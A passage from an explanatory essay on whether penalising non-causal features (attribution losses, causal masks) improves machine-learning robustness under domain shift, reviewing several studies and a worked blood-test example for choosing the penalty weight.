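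Some of the details bear directly on attribution losses. Five tasks had anti-causal features, the kind that a causal-graph target excludes. These features were poor predictors alone, yet adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains every time. Automatic discovery was no help either. FCI, the algorithm behind Adaptive-CaRe's mask, found direct causes in only one of the 14 tasks on which Nastl and Hardt report it. (Adaptive-CaRe accepts a looser set of edges, so its mask would probably not be empty that often.)

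They also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. The winning subsets all lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests, even though that skill is surely a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly.

Nastl and Hardt tested feature selection, not attribution losses. In terms of the blood-test model, they compared only λ = 0 and λ = ∞. Their causal feature sets were also very restrictive, with only five of 7,491 features used to predict death in hospital. The study is therefore strong evidence against strict masks with very large penalty weights, but weaker evidence about milder constraints.

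### Disputes over why all features won

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets where the causal models had fallen furthest behind. They point out that many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, were the ones whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains, while for many features not labelled causal that relationship hardly changed. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables had interfered, so the theory's assumptions did not hold and its prediction was not tested.

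They add a simulation in which the causal model does win:

y = ax + s·(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise.

Here x is the causal feature and the r's are the other features, with s = 1 in training and s = −1 in the test. The test shows that a model does badly when the relationships it relies on reverse. But if the equation describes the mechanism that produces y, the r's are causes too, and the test reversed a causal effect.

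Nastl and Hardt had already suggested that real causal effects may be local. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. For someone who has to write a target, it hardly matters whether the mask was wrong or the causes had changed. An expert who consulted the same research would have produced much the same mask, and the network would have done worse in the new domain in either case.

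Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), one of whom helped develop CREDO, offer a more specific explanation in *When Shift Happens*. They blame hidden causes whose distribution differs between domains. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with X inside every domain but falls with X in a regression on the pooled data, because a hidden cause shifts both X and the outcome between domains. Features that carry information about the hidden cause help correct this error, even if they don't affect the outcome themselves.

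A variation on the blood-test model shows how much such a feature can matter. Let severity be Y = X + U, where U is unrecorded, and let the blood test be Z = U + noise, with every variance again 1 and all means 0. The causal model predicts X and has an error of 1. The full model predicts X + 0.5Z and has an error of 0.5. If the average of U rises from 0 to 2 in a new region, the causal model's error rises to 5 and the full model's to 1.5. Penalising the blood test was the right precaution when the laboratory might fail, but here it would remove the model's only information about the change.

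In the slides for a later version of this work, *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy and colleagues report accuracies in new domains for the three groups of features that Nastl and Hardt defined:

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which protects the worst-off group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
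| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx, which evens out errors across domains | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For four of the five methods, nearly all the accuracy loss comes from narrowing the arguably causal features to the strictly causal ones. Going from all features to the arguably causal ones changes accuracy by less than two points, and slightly improves it for three methods. A mask that penalises only features that could hardly affect the outcome would probably have lowered accuracy only slightly on these data, but it might not have brought much benefit either.

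### When the causal predictor is safest

All of this is consistent with the theorem behind the hope for robustness, which concerns the worst case. As Nastl and Hardt state it, the predictor with the true causal coefficients has the smallest maximum error of any predictor over all possible interventions on the features. The theorem holds if the data contain every direct cause of the outcome and the mechanism that produces the outcome from its causes stays the same.

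In the original blood-test model, suppose something fixes Z at a value z for every patient. The error is then

1 + b²(1 + z²).

If z can be anything, this has no upper limit unless b = 0, and the causal predictor is the only safe one.

Most shifts are less extreme. If the test only becomes less sensitive, so that Z = cY + e₂ with c between ½ and 1, the causal predictor still has an error of 1. Ordinary training, with b = ½, has an error of at most 0.875, and a penalty weight of λ = 1 lowers that maximum to 0.83. The ordinary predictor has a larger error than the causal one only once the test has lost more than 60% of its sensitivity. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features gave the best accuracy only under a strong shift.

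Very large shifts are most plausible when people change their features to influence the model. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the example of a bank that decides on loans. Income affects whether applicants can repay, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on social background. If the bank's model rewards education, applicants may put their effort into getting a certificate and be no better able to repay, whereas those who respond to a model that rewards only income become better borrowers.

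Góis and colleagues prove that a strict enough causal classifier can then reach zero error, and keep it however much more effort applicants become willing to make. The proof assumes that no hidden factor can still prevent repayment once income is high enough, and that every applicant is able to reach that income. Without these assumptions, they split a classifier's extra error under a shift into bias from relationships that have changed and error from leaving features unused.

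The squared errors in the blood-test model follow a similar pattern. With no shift, ignoring the test adds 0.5 to the causal predictor's error. When the readings become meaningless, ignoring them adds no error, while relying on them adds 1 to the ordinary predictor's error. Which predictor is better depends on which case occurs in the future, and we can't determine that from the training data.

### Choosing the penalty weight

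In the blood-test model, choosing λ by validation accuracy always gives λ = 0, because validation data from the same laboratory contain the same useful readings. Engineers seldom have the kind of clean validation data that Kraus and colleagues used.

Even a few labelled examples from the new setting can help a good deal. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how to choose among linear models trained on different sets of features. One of their illustrations is a skin cancer model that moves to patients with a different skin tone, where one symptom will change and another may or may not. Given plenty of data from the old setting and a limited shift in the features, their procedure needs a number of new examples proportional to

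log(number of candidates) / gap,

where the gap is the difference in error between the best candidate and the next. They prove that no method can do substantially better, while ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/gap².

The same logic seems to apply to models trained with different penalty weights. After the laboratory's failure, the errors for λ = 0 and λ = ∞ differ by 1, so a few new patients might be enough to tell them apart. The errors for λ = 8 and λ = ∞ differ by only 0.04, so telling them apart would take 25 times as many patients with the best procedure and perhaps 625 times as many with cross-validation, but choosing the wrong one would add only 0.04 to the error.

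There is little published advice for cases with no data from the new setting. *Causal Regularization* (2019) recommends that anyone who wants a causal model regularise more strongly than prediction alone would justify, but it offers this as a starting point for discussion and bases it on a deliberately simple model. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports better results from selecting models by measures of conditional independence than by validation accuracy.

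For Adaptive-CaRe, Bhasker and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.00001 to 10 and found that the gap between training and test scores closed as λ increased. They propose using this gap to choose λ. However, their test data had already shifted from the training data. On ordinary validation data, the gap would mostly reflect overfitting, and with enough data it would be close to zero even at λ = 0.

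A more direct approach is to manufacture the shift. Shuffling the blood test results among the validation patients keeps their variance at 3 and breaks their link with the disease, which is exactly what the laboratory's failure does. Each candidate λ then has two validation errors, one on the original records and one on the shuffled records, and the engineer has to decide how much each should count. If the failure has probability p, the λ that minimises the expected error in this model is

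λ = 4p/(1 − p).

That gives 0.44 for a probability of 10%, 2 for one third and 8 for two thirds. These numbers apply only to this model, but the two validation errors can be measured for any network, and comparing them also shows whether the penalty has reduced the network's reliance on the feature. For images, someone would have to move or swap the suspect object instead of shuffling a column.

Shuffling the blood test checks only for the failure that the engineer thought of. If the real danger is a hidden cause whose average rises, as in the variation with U, the shuffle makes relying on the blood test look harmful to accuracy. The engineer would then choose a large λ, and the error in the new region would rise from 1.5 towards 5.
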